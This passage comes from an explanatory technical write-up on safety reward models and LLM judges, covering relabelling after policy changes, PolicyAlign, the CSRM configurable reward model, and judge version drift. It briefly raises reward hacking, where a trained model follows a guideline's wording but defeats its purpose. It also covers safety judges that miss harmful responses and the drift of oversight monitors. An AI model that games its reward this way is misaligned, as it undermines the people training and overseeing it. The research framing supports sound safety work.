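Two of the six pairs reverse, because the overview now beats both refusals. If the developer leaves the old pairs in the data, the reward model learns from contradictory examples. Ranked sets without an overview are still correct but contain no information about the new rule, so the developer also has to collect overviews. In OpenAI's human-labelled baseline of about 27,000 ratings, a topic that made up a quarter of the data would need about 6,700 new ratings.

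Annotators need new instructions before they can relabel data. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of annotators' work to find gaps in the instructions. Sometimes the team has to discard data or collect it again.

With rule-based rewards, the developer edits the policy descriptions in the grader's prompts and changes the response type for overview requests from "hard refusal" to "comply". Someone then corrects the affected labels in the small human-labelled test set and retunes the prompts against it. The developer also generates new ranked responses for the affected requests and refits the weights. A judge that reads a whole specification and gives one score has no such weights to refit, but its scores still need to be checked against labelled cases.

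| Step | Reward model | Judge with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | New guidance and examples for annotators | New rubric text and response types |
| Labels | New responses and rankings for the changed topic | Corrected labels in a small test set |
| Fitting | Retrain the reward model | Refit the weights in minutes |
| Check | Held-out comparisons on the changed topic | Labelled cases, including some whose correct verdict changed |
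| Trained model | New fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning | New fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning |

The last row is the same for both sources because editing the reward does not change a model that has already finished training. A developer who can't relabel in time can add rules to the outdated reward model, an approach that worked well in OpenAI's experiments, but still has to retrain the model with the revised reward.

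Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *PolicyAlign* that when a policy changes, training only on the new rules can make a model forget older behaviour, while full retraining is expensive. They instead train the model directly from the policy text, without a reward. GPT-5.4 writes requests that violate the policy, and the team keeps those where adding the policy to the prompt changes the model's response most. The model then responds to these requests without the policy in its prompt, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of a copy that has it.

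The team compared PolicyAlign with GRPO, using a reward model that was given the policy for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of unsafe responses on four tests fell from 31.5 percent to 7.0 percent with PolicyAlign and 7.5 percent with GRPO. Putting the policy in the prompt without training left 19.3 percent of responses unsafe. The model answered 94.4 percent of XSTest's safe prompts before training, 88.8 percent after PolicyAlign and 82.0 percent after GRPO.

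PolicyAlign is better suited to adding a prohibition than to loosening a rule, as in the car-theft example. Its training requests all violate the policy, so they would not include the overview questions that the model should now answer. The developer would have to add those separately.

### A reward model that reads the policy

A reward model that takes the current policy as input could avoid the need for relabelling. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper from Johns Hopkins and Meta, describes one such model, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM). CSRM reads a conversation, the latest response and a "safety configuration", which is a list of categories with a guideline for each. One game developer's configuration, for example, allows graphic fights but not severed limbs. The probabilities CSRM assigns to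 the words "safe" and "unsafe" provide both a verdict and a graded score.

The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training it with one fixed policy could have taught it to ignore the policy's text, as many of the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested seemed to do. The team therefore kept real conversations and varied the accompanying policy in two ways.

The first augmentation changes which categories are in the configuration. For each conversation, a reasoning model writes one new category that the response violates and one that it does not. The team randomly drops some of the original categories and may add either or both of the new ones. The response counts as unsafe if it violates any category in the resulting list.

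An overview of car theft might violate only a rule against criminal advice. Dropping that rule changes the overview's label from unsafe to safe, and adding an invented ban on any mention of vehicle crime changes it back. Earlier guard classifiers were also trained with randomly dropped categories, but dropping a category can't change a label from safe to unsafe, whereas adding an invented one can.

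The second augmentation changes how strict a category is. A language model lists subcategories of a category such as violence and ranks them by severity. It then writes several guidelines. The first forbids only the most severe subcategory, and each later one also forbids the next most severe. A response should get a lower score under a stricter guideline.

Some of the guidelines that language models wrote to be stricter caught fewer unsafe responses, so the team tested each pair of lenient and strict guidelines with a safety classifier. The classifier should flag nearly all the same responses under the strict guideline as it does under the lenient one, though it may also flag others. The team calculated a 95 percent lower confidence bound for the share flagged again and kept the pair only if the bound was above 0.95.

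If the lenient guideline flags 100 responses and the strict one flags 99 of them, the bound is about 0.953 and the pair passes. If the strict one flags only 98, the bound is about 0.938 and the pair fails. Even with perfect overlap, the pair passes only if the lenient guideline flags at least 59 responses.

The test doesn't require the strict guideline to flag anything extra, so two guidelines that flagged exactly the same responses would pass in either order, given enough responses. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the pairs that had passed and found that 85 percent were in the intended order.

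### The joint loss

CSRM trains on verdicts and comparisons together. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the comparisons, let z be the logarithm of the probability of "safe" divided by the probability of "unsafe". The loss for a response under two guidelines is

loss = −log σ(z_lenient − z_strict − m)

where m is an optional margin. (The paper prints the two z terms in the opposite order, which would reward the model for scoring a response higher under the stricter guideline. The order here fits its description of the method.)

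This is the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares one response under two guidelines instead of two responses under the same guideline. If CSRM gives a response an 80 percent chance of being safe under the lenient guideline and 30 percent under the strict one, the gap in log-odds is 2.23 and the loss is 0.10 with no margin. A model whose scores did not depend on the guideline would have a gap of zero and a loss of 0.69.

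The classification loss supplies the fixed zero point that comparisons lack, much as the safe and unsafe labels did for Dai and colleagues' cost model. The training data also included 83,000 comparisons from Safe RLHF. The team set the margin to zero for its main model. Raising it to 1 on a smaller Qwen model lowered the F1 score on unfamiliar policies from 0.89 to 0.76, probably because two guidelines can pass the strictness test without being far apart.

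### Verdicts and calibration

The team compared CSRM with guard classifiers, the Llama model it started from, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model that applies a policy supplied in its prompt. They trained CSRM on separate examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, but not on CoSApien or DynaBench, which test unfamiliar policies. The first four columns are F1 scores. The last is the calibration error on CoSApien, which is low if, for instance, about 80 of every 100 responses with a score of 0.8 are safe.

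| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.839 | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.131 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.803 | 0.951 | 0.869 | 0.382 | 0.156 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.762 | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.859 | 0.664 | 0.177 |
| CSRM | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.758 | 0.076 |

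CSRM's advantage is largest on CoSApien, though that set has only 200 prompts. On DynaBench it barely beats the model it started from. On WildGuardMix, which uses an ordinary policy, most of the models do equally well, so a company with conventional rules would gain little accuracy from CSRM.

Without the augmentation that adds and drops categories, CSRM's F1 score on CoSApien falls to 0.815. The strictness augmentation mainly helps with comparisons, and it raised accuracy on one test from 58 to 76 percent. The paper also attributes most of the improvement in calibration to the strictness augmentation, but the results don't clearly support this. Adding the strictness pairs lowered the calibration error on CoSApien from 0.141 to 0.123, and adding the invented categories then lowered it to 0.076.

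The team also tested how CSRM responds to edits a developer might make, using responses that violate a single category. With the usual rule in place, CSRM flagged 84 percent of them. Deleting the rule lowered this only to 72 percent, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it to about 14 percent. In the car-theft example, the reward could therefore still penalise most overviews if a developer only removed the old ban.

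If a developer adds a permission to the configuration but leaves the conflicting ban in place, the results are unpredictable. When both were present, CSRM flagged 83 percent of responses about financial crime but only 9 percent of those that violated privacy. The developer should rewrite the old clause and then test examples from each affected topic.

### What the trained models gained

To test CSRM as a reward, the team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on company policies that CSRM had not been trained on. Each policy came with only 40 prompts, so the team used Gemma 3 to generate more. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The team trained with REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to PPO that has no value model and normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group.

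The table compares CSRM with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used as a prompted judge. The paper's text mentions four policies, but it reports results for five.

| Policy | Llama judge: safety | Helpfulness | CSRM: safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.916 | 3.80 | 0.766 | 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.866 | 3.49 | 0.810 | 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.869 | 3.59 | 0.797 | 4.72 |
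| Language learning | 0.931 | 3.04 | 0.825 | 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.941 | 4.12 | 0.850 | 4.89 |

The models trained with CSRM were more helpful but less safe under every policy. They still had the higher combined score each time because that score, like the reward, multiplies safety by helpfulness. The paper suggests that the Llama judge made the model too cautious. If the safety figure is the share of responses that follow the policy, violations rose from about 8 to 23 in every 100. Extra violations may be tolerable for the Arab publisher, whose rules forbid any mention of alcohol, but few developers would accept such an increase for dangerous content.

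The loss of safety may come partly from the training method. The team also tried reward distillation, which samples responses in advance and trains the model to match the differences in their rewards. With this method, CSRM scored at most half a point below the Llama judge on safety, and up to 3.5 points above it, across all five policies. It was also more helpful under four of them. A developer who prefers REINFORCE++ could give the safety score more weight. The team tested this only for the Arab publisher's policy, where CSRM offered better combinations of safety and helpfulness than the other rewards.

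Llama Guard also served as a reward, but the REINFORCE++ results list identical figures for it under game development and language learning. At least one of those rows is probably a copying error, so neither row is useful evidence.

The paper does not specifically study reward hacking. A trained model might find responses that follow a guideline's wording but defeat its purpose, and longer training would give it more chances to do so. The team also did not compare CSRM with the option it is meant to replace, a reward model retrained on fresh labels for each policy. Nor did they use gpt-oss-safeguard as a reward. CSRM therefore looks promising for a company with several unusual policies, but a company with one policy and good labels has less reason to switch.

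### When the judge changes

A developer who pays to use another company's model as a judge doesn't control how long a version lasts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, reports that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. In the study, the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier version of Opus to a later one, and by 53 points between versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

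*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found smaller shifts when language models graded student essays. All five version changes made the judge more severe or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge became unavailable partway through the study. Neither study involved safety, but a safety reward depends on the same kind of scores.

Comparing a judge's average scores before and after a version change can miss the most damaging changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. The newer Mistral model gave 93 percent of proposals the same score.

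The Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the problem. The scores spread out somewhat when the researchers reworded the prompt, and did not collapse in a separate test on code reviews. A developer should therefore test a new version with the actual rubric and responses from the task.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. The last column gives the likely consequences for GRPO.

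| Change in the new version | Recommended action | Likely effect on a GRPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift but keep their order | Calibrate the scores | None if the whole group shifts equally, but thresholds and products are affected |
| The order changes | Rescore everything or keep the old version | Training favours different responses |
| Most scores become equal | Do not use the new version | Most groups provide no safety signal |

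About 200 calls on labelled cases were enough to tell these changes apart. However, Zhang and Yang chose the exact cut-offs after seeing some of their data, and the method has had only two further tests, on commercial models.

### Which checks to repeat

When the safety judge Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, Lee and colleagues rescored their whole offline test set for 14 US cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 percent of verdicts, depending on the dataset.

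Because the new version agreed so closely with the old one, it also kept the old weakness. On WildGuardTest, it confidently passed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 before, and still raised no confident false alarms. Comparing a new version only with the old one can't reveal errors they share, so a developer needs human labels as well.

The team kept its confidence threshold at 93 percent because 97.3 percent of the new version's confident verdicts were right, above the required 95 percent. Choosing the threshold again from the 100 calibration responses would have lowered it to 86 percent because of just one or two items. A lower threshold sends fewer responses to the stronger judge, so a chance result could have weakened the safeguard.

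Lee and colleagues' rule for repeating checks distinguishes a new version of the same judge from a different judge.

| Check | After an update | After a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording and threshold | Keep them if confident verdicts are still accurate enough | Choose and test them again |
| Errors on human-labelled responses | Repeat on all offline items | Repeat on all offline items |
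| Amount of harm the judge passes during training | Measure again in runs with the new version | Measure again |
| Human audit of late rollouts | Repeat if the training results are unclear | Repeat |

The evidence for the rule is limited because Jev's update changed very little. The team also trained Llama with the old version and Qwen with the new one, so the training results can't isolate the effect of the update. The Mistral collapse followed what looked like a minor update, so version numbers aren't a reliable measure of how much has changed. If the offline checks show a large difference, it would be safer to treat the update as a replacement.

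With rule-based rewards, changing the grader also requires refitting the weights, because the new grader's probabilities may differ even when its yes-or-no verdicts are the same. After a policy change, high agreement with the old verdicts is no longer the goal, because a judge that still agreed with them on the car-theft questions would be applying the old rule.

These checks assume that the developer knows about the change. Sunkavalli recommends pinning the judge's exact version where the provider allows it, and rescoring a fixed set of cases on a schedule. The fixed set is especially useful during reinforcement learning, because the average reward moves anyway as the trained model changes. Any change in the scores of these fixed responses must come from the judge.

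*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea for monitoring AI products. The monitor regularly mixed human-labelled cases into the stream that the judge was scoring. It detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. Li's test stays valid however often someone checks the result, whereas a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams where nothing had changed.

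In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift needed about 100. Examples for a safety judge need to be selected more deliberately, because fewer than 2 percent of the responses in Jev's offline test were confident misses, and a random set of 20 would usually contain none. A developer should add known misses and examples from rare but serious categories, since a change in how the judge scores them could do harm without moving the average.
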